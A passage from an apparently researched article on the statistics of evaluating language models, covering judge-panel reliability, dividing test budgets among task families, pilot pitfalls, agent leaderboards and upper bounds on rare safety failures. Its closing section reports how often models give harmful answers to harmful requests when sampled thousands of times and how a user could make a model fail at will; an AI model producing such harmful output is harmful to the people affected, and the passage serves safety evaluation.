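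An evaluator who only wants to know how one particular judge scores two systems can drop the judge term, just as the between-item term drops out for a fixed benchmark. With 80 MT-Bench items, this lowers the smallest significant gap implied by Anand's figures from 0.54 points to about 0.25. But most readers want to know which system is better, and the judge term is needed for that because one judge's preferences can make the answer wrong.

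### Changing the rubric or comparing answers in pairs

Anand gave all four sets the same general rubric, then tested MT-Bench again with its own scoring instructions. These use a scale from 1 to 10 and give the judge reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding questions. On the 38 systems, 33 items and eight judges common to both tests, the share of variance due to differences between systems rose from 4.8% to 8.4%. The limit with one judge rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to three. (The match with the 0.798 for six judges is a coincidence.)

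The gain came mostly from spreading the systems' average scores further apart. On a common scale, the smallest significant gap fell only from 0.61 to 0.56 points.

With MT-Bench's own instructions, a reliability of 0.75 requires either 77 items with one judge or 30 items with two. A reliability of 0.78 requires either 209 items with one judge or 30 items with three. No number of items is enough to reach 0.80 with one judge, because 0.80 is just above the limit for a single judge.

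In *pairwise scoring*, the judge decides which of two answers is better. Judges may agree on this even when they disagree on how many points each answer deserves. Anand compared 12 systems with a fixed opponent, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, using 24 items, four judges and two scores per comparison. The limit with one judge rose to 0.986 (95% interval 0.934 to 1).

Pairwise scoring introduces a bias from the order of the answers. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. The advantage varied between systems and reached 25 points for one, so subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't remove it. The evaluator should have the judge score every pair in both orders and average the results, which doubles the number of judge calls.

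Even with balanced order and one judge, the smallest significant gap between two systems' win rates is 19.1 points with 30 items and 10.1 points with 500. Anand attributes this to the difficulty of measuring small differences in a win-or-lose result. But his estimated variances imply that the smallest significant gap would still be about 9 points with unlimited items, so at 500 items most of the error comes from the choice of judge. Reliability can be near 1 even though this gap is large, because the systems' win rates ranged from 10% to 87%, which makes most of them easy to rank.

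Pairwise scoring can lose its advantage over separate scores when results are averaged over several judges and prompts. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing compared pairwise scoring and separate scores from 1 to 5 with human votes on 4,676 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' replies. With one judge and one prompt, pairwise scoring agreed with people slightly more often (68.3% of the time, against 67.0%). After averaging over three judges and five prompts, separate scores agreed with people more often (72.5%, against 69.6%).

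### What published comparisons report

In a sample from a pool of 628 papers published between 2024 and 2026, Anand also found 227 that compare systems using a judge. A model extracted the details, and a person who independently checked 30 papers agreed with the model 88% of the time.

| What the paper reports | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| The name of the judge | 91.2% |
| The number of items | 70.0% |
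| Any measure of uncertainty | 45.8% |
| The exact version of the judge | 38.8% |
| Whether the evaluation was repeated | 19.8% |
| Control of the order of answers | 15.9% |

Seventeen of the improvements claimed in these papers were on MT-Bench. Their median was 0.17 points after conversion to the 0-to-5 scale, and all were smaller than the 0.54 points that 80 items could distinguish. That threshold comes from the general rubric and all nine judges, so it may be too strict for papers that used MT-Bench's own instructions. The median improvement would still be below the 0.25-point threshold for a single fixed judge.

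The median of 53 claimed improvements in win rate was 7.0 points, less than the 8.6-point advantage an answer gets from appearing first. A small improvement may still be real, but these designs could not have shown it reliably.

### Variation from the judge and the wording of its prompt

Evaluators also choose the wording of the judge's instructions. Messing measured how much this matters on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, using 141 answers from four models. Three judges scored each answer as safe or unsafe, with five versions of the instructions.

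| Source | Share of the variance of the average score |
|---|---|
| Judges differing in overall strictness | 43.8% |
| Answers differing within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular answers | 16.7% |
| Judges reacting differently to the wording | 12.4% |
| Wording, averaged over judges | Less than 0.5% |

Wording hardly changed the average score across all judges, but it raised some judges' scores and lowered others'. An evaluator using one judge would therefore see an effect of wording that mostly cancels out when a panel's scores are averaged.

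Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would reduce the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Five wordings and eight repeated scores would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost. Replacing some items with additional judges would reduce the standard error by 9% at no extra cost.

Ignoring variation between judges and wordings makes large samples misleading. Messing simulated evaluations on the Chatbot Arena data, each with one judge and one wording, and computed ordinary 95% intervals that accounted only for variation between items. With 2,000 pairs of answers, only 78% of these intervals contained the average over all judges and wordings, because adding items had narrowed each interval around the result for a single judge and wording.

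Messing's model leaves out V_sj, judges' preferences for particular systems. The shares therefore apply to the average safety score of these four models, and a comparison between the models could have further error.

### Human raters

Human raters also have preferences, and whether they are more reliable than judge models depends on the task. Anand compared the two on SummEval, a collection of summaries written by 16 systems and scored by three experts and five crowd workers. His figures imply a limit of about 0.75 for a single expert, 0.60 for a single crowd worker and between 0.88 and 0.93 for a single judge model. He notes that this old summarization task probably makes the judge models look better than they are.

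*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) found the opposite for essays by students of Chinese. With two raters and two tasks of each type, reliability was 0.81 for trained human raters and 0.71 for AI models. A third rater added little in either case. The study had only 30 students, and its models ranged from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so newer models might do better.

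Reliable scores can still be wrong. On SummEval, going from 10 items and one judge to 50 items and nine judges raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959, but the correlation between the judges' and experts' rankings of the systems rose only from 0.596 to 0.710. Human labels are therefore still needed to check a panel of judges, even when the panel is more consistent than the human raters.

The number of raters needed depends on how similar the models are. *How Many Raters Do You Need?* finds in simulations that comparing similar models requires more raters than evaluators usually recruit.

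### Improve the rubric, then add judges, then add items

An evaluator should start with the rubric and the scoring method, because a better judge reduces the number of items and human labels needed. In the running example, raising the judge's sensitivity and specificity to 95% cuts the number of items from about 2,050 to 1,275 if the error rates are known. It also cuts the minimum number of human labels for the correction from about 1,030 to 250. Adding reference answers, clearer criteria or pairwise comparison may achieve part of this reduction with little effort. The evaluator should test each change on human-labelled answers, because a more detailed rubric isn't always better. In a small trial by Anand, a checklist separated systems about a quarter as well as a general rubric.

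The next step is to add judges, preferably from different model families. If three judges with the original error rates made independent mistakes, a majority vote would accept 97% of good answers and reject 90% of bad ones, and the task family would need about 1,330 items. Real judges share some mistakes, so the actual number would be between 1,330 and 2,050. Each new judge may also need calibrating, and *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) points out that a larger panel uses more of a limited supply of human labels. Someone who only wants one model's pass rate may do better to spend the money on those labels, because all the judges on a panel can be too severe, as the English essays showed.

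Adding items is worthwhile once the judges are no longer the main source of error. In practice, a growing budget should go toward both more items and more judges. For comparing systems on MT-Bench with the general rubric, Anand calculates that the best use of 120 judge calls is 30 items with four judges, and the best use of 1,080 calls is 108 items with ten judges. In both cases, each judge scores each answer only once.

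## Dividing a budget among task families

Most evaluations have one budget for several task families, so adding items to one family leaves fewer for the others. Suppose the evaluator in the running example has a budget of 1,000 independent items, runs each one once, and for now can trust every score. How to divide the items between formatting and judgement depends on whether the evaluator will report one overall score or a separate pass rate for each family.

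### The most precise overall score

The overall score is a weighted average of the family pass rates, with weights that add up to 1. A family with n items and weight w, whose individual results have standard deviation σ, adds w²σ²/n to the variance of the overall score.

One more item lowers that amount to w²σ²/(n + 1), a saving of w²σ²/(n(n + 1)). With equal weights and 500 items in each family, an extra judgement item saves about five times as much variance as an extra formatting item. Moving items from formatting to judgement therefore helps until an extra item saves the same amount in either family. This happens when wσ/n is the same for both, which gives

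**items for a family = total items × wσ / (sum of wσ over all families)**

The rule is called *Neyman allocation*, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. It rarely gives whole numbers, but *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) shows that an evaluator can find the best whole-number division by assigning items one at a time, each to the family where it most reduces the variance of the overall estimate.

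In the running example, σ is 0.218 for formatting and 0.490 for judgement. With equal weights, formatting gets 308 items and judgement gets 692.

The improvement over an equal split is small. The standard error of the overall score falls from 1.20 to 1.12 points, about the same reduction as adding 150 items to an equal split. Standard deviations of pass/fail results don't differ much unless one pass rate is close to 0% or 100%. For two equally weighted families with pass rates of 20% and 50%, Neyman allocation reduces the variance by only about 1%.

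When the items are divided unevenly, the evaluator has to compute each family's pass rate first and then apply the weights. If the evaluator averages all 1,000 results together instead, the judgement family counts for 69% of the score, and the expected overall score is 70.8% rather than the intended equal-weight score of 77.5%.

### The same precision in every family

Someone who reports the families separately may want the same margin of error for each. The variance of a family's pass rate is σ²/n, so the number of items must be proportional to σ² instead of σ. This gives 165 formatting items and 835 judgement items.

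| Division | Formatting items | Judgement items | Formatting margin | Judgement margin | Standard error of overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 500 | 500 | ±1.9 points | ±4.3 points | 1.20 points |
| Neyman allocation | 308 | 692 | ±2.4 points | ±3.7 points | 1.12 points |
| Equal precision | 165 | 835 | ±3.3 points | ±3.3 points | 1.20 points |

With two equally weighted families, the equal-precision division always gives the same standard error for the overall score as an equal split. An evaluator can therefore get equal margins of error for both families without making the overall score less precise.

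The same rule applies when the goal is to keep the largest error among several estimates small. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Saha and colleagues for a judge that scores many answers repeatedly. The method is designed to limit the largest error, so the number of times the judge scores each answer is proportional to that answer's variance.

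Equal margins of error may not be equally useful across task families, because 165 formatting items would produce only about eight failures. An evaluator mainly worried about rare failures needs a different calculation.

When we compare two models on the same items, σ is the standard deviation of the difference between their results. With the disagreement rates assumed earlier (6% for formatting and 20% for judgement), Neyman allocation gives 353 formatting items and 647 judgement items.

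### When items differ in cost

If items cost different amounts, the evaluator should compare the variance saved per dollar. Morikawa and colleagues divide the saving from one more item by its cost, c, which changes the best division to

**items for a family ∝ wσ / √c**

where ∝ means "proportional to". Suppose a judgement item costs ten times as much as a formatting item. The ratio of formatting to judgement items is then (0.218/0.490) × √10, or about 1.4, so the cheaper family now gets more items even though its results vary less.

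With $1 formatting items and $10 judgement items, a budget of $5,000 gives:

| Division | Formatting items | Judgement items | Standard error of overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman allocation with costs | 617 | 438 | 1.25 points |
| Same number of items in each | 454 | 454 | 1.26 points |
| Neyman allocation without costs | 213 | 478 | 1.35 points |
| Same amount of money for each | 2,500 | 250 | 1.56 points |

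Splitting the money equally among families is the worst of these choices, because it pays for far more formatting items than are needed for the overall score. Using the same number of items from each family is almost as good as the best design here, because the high cost of judgement items happens to offset their high variance.

In the equal-precision division, the ratio of items has to match the ratio of variances regardless of what the items cost. Higher costs only reduce the number of items the evaluator can buy.

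If the evaluator runs items more than once, σ² becomes the between-item variance plus the run-to-run variance divided by the number of runs, and c includes the cost of all the runs. With the best division of the budget, the variance of the overall score is the square of the sum of wσ√c over the families, divided by the budget. This variance is lowest when each family's σ²c is as small as possible, and the earlier rule for the best number of runs per item minimizes σ²c. The evaluator can therefore choose the number of runs separately for each family and then divide the budget.

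### Judge errors and related items

The value of σ should include every source of error that shrinks as the family gets more items. In the running example, correcting for the judge's mistakes raises the variance of one judgement result from 0.24 to 0.481. If items cost the same in both families, the best division becomes 239 formatting items and 761 judgement items.

The overall score now has a standard error of 1.44 points. If the evaluator had overlooked the judge's errors and kept the original 308 and 692 items, the standard error would have been only slightly higher, at 1.46 points. Uncertainty about the judge's error rates has a larger effect. Both figures assume the rates are known, but if the evaluator estimates them from 500 human-labelled answers, the standard error rises to about 1.8 points, however the test items are divided.

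Correlation between related formatting items shifts the division the other way, toward the formatting family. If that family has eight prompts per constraint type and a correlation of 0.1 within each type, its design effect is 1.7, which raises σ from 0.218 to 0.284. With an accurate judge, the division would be 367 formatting items and 633 judgement items. Adjusting for judge error as well gives 291 and 709, close to the original division.

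### Who sets the weights

The weights determine what the overall score means. A company that plans to use a model can take them from its own traffic. If 90% of its requests are formatting tasks, the overall pass rate is 91.5%, compared with 77.5% with equal weights. The developer of a public benchmark has no single user's traffic to go by, so they often weight the families equally. Weights can also reflect the harm that a failure would cause, which the score's users know better than the evaluator does.

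Evaluators should set the weights before seeing the results, because the weights can change which model scores higher. Suppose a second model passes 90% of formatting items and 66% of judgement items. With equal weights, it scores 78.0% and the first model scores 77.5%. With 90% of the weight on formatting, it scores 87.6% and the first model scores 91.5%.

However the budget is divided, the evaluator can still compute a score for other weights, because the family pass rates do not depend on the weights. But that score will be less precise than if the budget had been divided with those weights in mind. When readers are likely to apply their own weights, a sensible default is to measure every family's pass rate with equal precision.

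### Minimum counts

Neyman allocation can leave a family with too few items to estimate its own pass rate precisely. With 90% of the weight on formatting, it assigns 800 items to formatting and 200 to judgement. The overall score then has a standard error of 0.78 points, but the judgement pass rate has a margin of error of plus or minus 6.8 points.

Morikawa and colleagues warn that optimizing one average can neglect groups with a low weight or variance, even when those groups matter for fairness, safety or policy. They recommend setting a minimum number of items per group and choosing in advance which groups to report separately.

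Setting a minimum number of items per family often makes the overall score only slightly less precise. If the evaluator requires at least 300 judgement items, the margin for judgement narrows to 5.5 points, and the standard error of the overall score rises from 0.78 to 0.79 points. The evaluator can set each family's minimum by choosing the widest acceptable margin and applying the earlier sample-size formula. Families that would fall below their minimum get exactly that minimum, and Neyman allocation divides the remaining items among the others.

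### How a small pilot can starve a family

So far, we have assumed that the evaluator knows the standard deviations. In practice, the evaluator estimates them from a pilot or from earlier models, and the estimates may be wrong.

Moderate errors in estimating σ do little harm. Suppose three of 20 formatting items fail in the pilot, although the true failure rate is 5%. The estimated σ is then 0.357 instead of 0.218, so formatting gets about 420 items instead of 308, and the standard error of the overall score rises from 1.12 to 1.15 points.

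An estimate of zero variability is far worse. If none of the 20 formatting items fails, which has a 36% chance, Neyman allocation gives formatting no more items, and the other 980 go to judgement. The evaluator would then report a formatting pass rate of 100% and an overall score that is on average 2.5 points too high, more than three times the calculated standard error of 0.78 points.

Morikawa and colleagues simulated this failure with a pool of 100,000 items in five groups. The model's error rate ranged from 2% in the largest group, which contained half the items, to 35% in the smallest. They also tested the methods on CivilComments, a set of online comments. A fixed text classifier had labelled the comments, and they were divided into five groups by the classifier's confidence. The table gives the squared error of each method relative to Neyman allocation with the true variances, across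 budgets from 100 to 2,000 items.

| Method | Simulated groups | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 1.36 to 1.49 | 1.01 to 1.21 |
| Pilot, then one division using the estimated variances | 3.8 to 37.9 | 1.3 to 15.7 |
| Item by item, using the estimated variances | 4.7 to 78.8 | 1.8 to 33.6 |
| TS-Neyman | 0.99 to 1.14 | 0.90 to 1.08 |

Values slightly below 1 reflect chance in the simulations. On CivilComments, the two methods that rely on the estimated variances did worse relative to the ideal design as the budget grew. A group with no errors in the pilot gets almost no further items, so the error in its estimate barely shrinks while the ideal design keeps getting more accurate. An evaluator with a small pilot would have done much better by ignoring the pilot and splitting the items equally.

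The problem is less severe when scores are continuous, because even a few results usually show some variation. In Morikawa and colleagues' tests with continuous scores, using the estimated variances raised the squared error by 68% to 196% with two pilot items per group, but by less than 2% with five. An evaluator needs far more pilot items when results are pass/fail. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, they would have to test 59 formatting items if the pass rate is 95%, and 299 if it is 99%.

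### Three ways to avoid a zero estimate

The simplest remedy is to add one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure to each family's pilot before computing its standard deviation. If all 20 formatting items pass, the adjusted pass rate is 21/22, or 95.5%. If 12 of 20 judgement items pass, the adjusted rate is 13/22, or 59%. Neyman allocation then gives formatting 298 of the 1,000 items, close to the ideal 308.

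Setting a minimum number of items per family also keeps any family from being left with almost none. It protects against problems that the imaginary results do not address, such as a pilot that happened to contain only easy items.

TS-Neyman updates the division after every result. For each group, it keeps a range of plausible variances, which narrows as results come in. Before each new item, it draws one value at random from each range, calculates how much an extra item would reduce the variance of the overall estimate if that value were right, and gives the item to the group with the largest reduction. A group with few results has a wide range, so the method will sometimes draw a high value for it and give it another item even if it has had no failures yet. On CivilComments with 2,000 items, the method gave the group with the lowest confidence an average of 695 items, close to the ideal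 of 703. The item-by-item method without random draws gave that group 1,506.

TS-Neyman needs each result before it can choose the next item. This is easy when a program scores the answers, but slow when people do. Its guarantees hold only for large samples and a fixed number of groups.

### Using the pilot without biasing the result

If an evaluator uses a pilot to decide how many more items to test, pooling the two rounds can bias the estimated pass rate. For example, suppose the true pass rate is 90% and the evaluator tests two items, then adds eight more only if one passed and the other failed. Both items pass 81% of the time, giving an estimate of 100%. They differ 18% of the time, and the estimate then averages 82%. Both fail in the remaining 1% of cases, giving an estimate of 0%. The average across all cases is 95.8%, almost six points too high, because the evaluator stops whenever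 the first two items pass.

A larger pilot and a reasonable minimum count greatly reduce the bias. Shen and colleagues avoid it by computing separate averages for the pilot and the main round, then combining them with a weight fixed before testing starts. This method requires at least one new result from each group in the main round. An evaluator can also leave the pilot out of the final estimate if the main round provides enough results without it.

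### Tests on language models

Neyman allocation can also improve an evaluation of a single benchmark if the evaluator can sort its items into groups with different variances. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, sort the items using a smaller, cheaper model before anyone labels an answer from the model under test. The smaller model answers each question ten times. Questions on which all ten answers agree form one group, and the rest go into four groups by how much the answers differ in meaning.

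The method then estimates each group's standard deviation from how often the cheaper model's repeated answers agree, and adds 0.75. Since the standard deviation of a pass/fail result can't exceed 0.5, the added constant makes up most of the total. As a result, the sampling rate in the most uncertain group is at most 1.67 times that in the most certain one, so no group is severely undersampled. Each group also gets at least one label.

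Liu and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks, three with text questions and one with images. With 70 labels, it reduced the squared error by up to 28% compared with random sampling. It needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same precision, with an average reduction of 22.9%. These savings don't include the cost of running the cheaper model.

A breakdown for MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a general-knowledge test, shows how much of the gain comes from the division itself:

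| Division among the five groups | Squared error compared with random sampling |
|---|---|
| Equal | 90.9% |
| In proportion to group size | 91.4% |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 83.7% |
| Neyman allocation with true standard deviations | 82.8% |

About half the improvement comes from grouping the questions, and the rest from allocating by estimated variability. Knowing the standard deviations exactly would have added less than one percentage point.

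Liu and colleagues chose all four benchmarks because a program can check the answers. They note that scoring noise makes open-ended tasks harder.

An older study of human-scored translations suggests caution with judgement tasks. In *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation*, Saldías, Foster and colleagues (2022) tried to predict the average score a professional rater would give a whole test set from the scores of a sample. They grouped text segments by document and estimated each document's variability from automatic quality metrics.

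| Method | Average error, English to German | Average error, Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.171 | 0.290 |
| In proportion to document size | 0.158 | 0.250 |
| Neyman allocation, variances from automatic metrics | 0.213 | 0.356 |
| Neyman allocation, variances from human scores so far | 0.231 | 0.418 |

Sampling in proportion to document size reduced the error by 8% to 14%, while Neyman allocation with estimated variances raised it by 23% to 44%. The automatic metrics predicted the human scores poorly, with correlations of only 0.28 to 0.47. Using the human scores themselves increased the error further, probably because documents averaged only about ten segments and each estimate relied on a few scores. Saldías and colleagues also tried smoothing the estimates, but no version beat proportional sampling.

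The running example has two large families instead of many short documents, so its variances are much easier to estimate. But an evaluator who splits a judgement family into many small subtopics has the same problem as Saldías and colleagues, and should sample the subtopics in proportion to their weights.

### Moving runs among fixed items

When the goal is to estimate a model's score on a fixed benchmark and every item gets several runs, evaluators can use Neyman allocation to divide the runs among the items. Each item is then its own group, and the items the model passes about half the time get the most runs.

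Shen and colleagues tested this with six of Alibaba's Qwen models on 18 sets of questions in mathematics, science and programming. They generated 1,024 answers to each question to establish the true pass rates, then simulated evaluations with much smaller budgets. One of the 108 combinations of model and question set had no run-to-run variance, which left 107 to analyse.

Their method first runs every item the same number of times, for instance four times when the budget is eight runs per item. With so few runs, many items pass or fail every time, so using their estimated variances directly would bring back the zero problem. The method therefore estimates each item's variance partly from its own runs and partly from the results across all items. If most items in a set gave mixed results, an item that passed all four runs probably has some variance too.

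| Average runs per item | Variance reduction with pooled estimates | Variance reduction with each item's own estimate | Variance reduction with known pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.8% | 5.7% | 59.3% |
| 16 | 19.9% | 7.4% | 60.1% |
| 32 | 27.0% | 8.1% | 60.5% |
| 64 | 33.6% | 8.5% | 60.7% |

All reductions are relative to giving every item the same number of runs. The method that relied on each item's own estimate did poorly even though Shen and colleagues chose its pilot size with hindsight. A version of TS-Neyman adapted to pass/fail results came within two percentage points of the pooled method at every budget.

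The pooled method did worse than equal runs for one of the 107 combinations, a 100-question mathematics set with the model Qwen3.5-4B, where its variance was up to 2.4% higher. The model passed 96 of the 100 questions either less than 20% or more than 80% of the time, and a short pilot could not reliably identify which questions varied most.

Waiting for the pilot to finish also takes time, so Shen and colleagues started some of the later runs early, based on partial pilot results. With at least 16 runs per item, this method took less time overall than equal runs to reach the same precision, but with eight it took more.

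These gains apply only to claims about the fixed questions. With the variances from the earlier judgement pilot and eight runs per item, run-to-run variance is only 0.0125 of a total of 0.1625, so reducing it by 12.8% lowers the variance for new items by about 1%.

### More families or more items in each

The divisions above assume the evaluator cares only about the families in the test. If two families stand for a broader range of behaviour, the choice of families is another source of error. Suppose pass rates across all relevant families have a standard deviation of 15 points. With two randomly chosen families, the standard error from that choice is 15/√2, or 10.6 points, compared with about one point from sampling the 1,000 items. Spreading the items over 20 families reduces the error from choosing families to 3.4 points.

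*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in leaderboards for AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software. An agent consists of a model and a *scaffold*, the program that gives the model its tools and carries out its actions. The main data were nearly 30,000 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covering nine benchmarks, 54 models and 13 scaffolds.

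They measured how reliably each benchmark ranked the models, on the same 0-to-1 scale that Anand used for judges. Reliability ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise a benchmark's reliability by at most about 0.10, because much of the error comes from models doing better with some scaffolds than with others. On Online-Mind2Web, which tests website use, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

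Each model also does better on some benchmarks than on others, relative to its competitors. With a fixed number of scaffolds, the error variance in a ranking across benchmarks has the form

**error variance = scaffold part + benchmark part / number of benchmarks + task part / total number of tasks**

Spreading the same number of tasks over more benchmarks shrinks the middle term and leaves the others unchanged. Hardy and colleagues calculate that going from one benchmark to nine would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75 with the same total number of tasks.

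Running all nine benchmarks in full costs more than $47,000. A balanced selection of tasks would give comparable reliability for about $19,000. If a reliability of 0.71 is enough, about 14 tasks from each benchmark would suffice and would cost $8,144, which is 83% less than the full set.

These projections assume that the benchmarks already exist and are about equally informative. If a new benchmark would have to be built, adding tasks to an old one may be cheaper. The estimates are also uncertain, since most of the nine benchmarks had results from only two scaffolds. For Online-Mind2Web, the estimated agreement between rankings from two different scaffolds was 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577.

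The conclusion changes if the evaluator is choosing a complete agent rather than a model. Scaffold differences are then part of what the test is meant to measure, and each benchmark's reliability for ranking the agents on similar tasks was already between 0.935 and 0.994.

### Large families and very long tasks

Families also differ in size when evaluators collect tasks from several sources. METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks grouped into families, with about eight runs per task for each model.

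One way to limit the influence of large families is to weight each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts four times as much as a family with one task. It would count 16 times as much if all tasks had equal weight, and the same if all families had equal weight.

Under the design effect formula, sixteen tasks with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 16/(1 + 15 × 0.2) = 4 independent tasks, which matches the weight the square-root rule gives them. If the tasks in a family are less correlated than this, the rule gives large families too little weight for the most precise average. Kwa and colleagues also accounted for the family structure in their confidence intervals by resampling families, then tasks, then runs.

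The shortage of very long tasks is harder to fix. The original suite had 14 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more. METR (2026) raised the number to 31 when it expanded the suite to 228 tasks. If a model always completed half of these long tasks and always failed the other half, the margin of error for its pass rate on such tasks would be about 26 points with 14 independent tasks and 18 points with 31, and extra runs would not narrow it. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

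As models improve, they pass nearly all the short tasks, so those tasks provide little information about a model's time horizon. The long tasks are now the useful ones, but they also take the most work to add. Kwa and colleagues timed more than 800 attempts by people, totalling 2,529 hours, to establish how long the original tasks take, and each new eight-hour task requires at least another working day from a skilled professional.

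## Rare failures and safety thresholds

A developer deciding whether to release a model often has to show that a serious failure, such as helping someone make a weapon, happens less often than some limit. If the model fails none of 100 test items, its estimated failure rate and the usual standard error are both zero. But a model with a true failure rate of 2% would also fail none of them 13% of the time. The evaluator therefore needs an *upper bound*, a rate that the true one is unlikely to exceed.

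Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that an underestimate of a failure rate can leave a real danger undetected, while an overestimate causes false alarms or misdirects auditing effort. Even a low limit of 0.1% allows a thousand failures a day if the system handles a million daily requests. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, warn that events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent at the scale of deployment.

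### The rule of three

Suppose the true failure rate is p and the evaluator runs n independent items once each. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

**95% upper bound with no failures ≈ 3/n**

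By the *rule of three*, if 300 items produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. The bound is one-sided because the evaluator only wants to rule out higher rates.

A test can also allow a few failures, but it then needs more items. The last column shows how often a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass the test for a 1% limit.

| Failures allowed | Items to support a rate below 1% | Items to support a rate below 0.1% | Chance of passing the 1% test at a true rate of 0.1% |
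|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 | 97% |

The zero-failure design needs the fewest items, but it fails about a quarter of models with a true failure rate one-tenth of the limit. A model at half the limit would pass only 22% of the time. The evaluator should choose the number of allowed failures before testing. Extending the test to 473 items after a model fails at 299, and then to 628 if it fails again, raises the chance of passing from 5% to 9% for a model with a true failure rate of 1%.

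Related items weaken the bound. If 300 prompts come from ten attack templates and all prompts from a template pass or fail together, the test has only ten independent trials, and the bound is 26% instead of 1%. When failures are this rare, the judge's false alarms can also outnumber them. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers will raise about 100 false alarms in 10,000 items that contain ten real failures.

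### Why a low variance does not mean a small sample

At a failure rate of 0.1%, the standard deviation of one result is √(0.001 × 0.999), or 0.032, compared with 0.218 for the formatting family and 0.490 for the judgement family. The earlier formula therefore gives a sample size of only five items for a margin of plus or minus 3 points.

A margin of 3 percentage points is useless here because it is 30 times the failure rate. Failures occur once in a thousand items on average, so a 95% chance of seeing at least one requires 2,995 items. The zero-failure test requires the same number because it uses the same equation.

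If the evaluator wants to estimate the rate, the margin should be a fraction of it. For a margin of r times the failure rate, the formula becomes

n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (p × r²).

Estimating a 0.1% failure rate to within half its value takes about 15,400 items. Estimating the formatting family's 5% failure rate with the same relative precision takes only about 290. Rarer failures take more items because the margin shrinks faster than the standard deviation as the failure rate falls.

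### Dividing items by required bound or by severity

Because Neyman allocation favours families with large standard deviations, it can give the fewest items to the gravest failures, which are often the rarest.

Suppose a safety evaluation has three families: rude replies, leaks of personal data, and help with dangerous chemistry. The developer sets failure-rate limits of 5%, 1% and 0.1%. If the evaluator allows no failures, the exact version of the rule of three requires 59, 299 and 2,995 items. Each number depends only on the limit, so the evaluator can compute it without a pilot.

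If the budget doesn't allow all 3,353 items, the evaluator can allocate a smaller number among the families by severity. Let s be the harm from one failure, and assume that the families are equally common in use. If no failures occur in a family's n items, the upper bound on its harm is about s × 3/n. This bound is equal across families when n is proportional to s. The sum of the bounds is smallest when n is proportional to √s, because one more item lowers a family's bound by about 3s/n².

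The table divides 1,000 items among three task families with assumed severities of 1, 5 and 50. Neyman allocation uses expected failure rates of 2%, 0.3% and 0.02% and equal family weights. Each bound assumes no failures in that family's items.

| Division | Rude replies | Leaks of personal data | Dangerous chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman allocation | 670 items, bound 0.45% | 262 items, bound 1.1% | 68 items, bound 4.3% |
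| In proportion to severity | 18 items, bound 15.3% | 89 items, bound 3.3% | 893 items, bound 0.33% |
| In proportion to the square root of severity | 97 items, bound 3.0% | 217 items, bound 1.4% | 686 items, bound 0.44% |

Under Neyman allocation, the upper bound on the failure rate for dangerous chemistry is 43 times the limit. Multiplying the weights by severity would raise the family's allocation to about 631 items, but only because the calculation assumes a failure rate of 0.02%. A pilot of ordinary size would almost certainly contain no failures, so the estimated standard deviation would be zero.

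The square-root rule is a reasonable default when the severities are rough guesses, because it makes the division less sensitive to errors in them. If some kinds of request are more common than others, the evaluator should multiply each severity by the family's share of use. But no division of 1,000 items can support the 0.1% limit, so the developer has to test more items or make a weaker claim.

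### Many items run once, or one item run many times

When independent items are each run once, the rule of three bounds the average failure rate over the kinds of request they represent. Running one item 299 times without a failure bounds only that item's failure rate.

How failures are spread across requests matters for safety. One model might fail 0.1% of the time on every request, like the even family described earlier, while another, like the split family, always fails on one request in a thousand and never on the rest. Anyone who finds one of those requests can make the second model fail at will. The first model takes repeated attempts, but a user who tries any request a thousand times has a 63% chance of causing at least one failure.

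Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harmful behaviour single runs miss. They gave five models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark, with no added tricks to get round the models' safeguards. For each request, a judge model scored one answer generated by always choosing the most probable next word, and 10,000 answers sampled at a temperature of 1.

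| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

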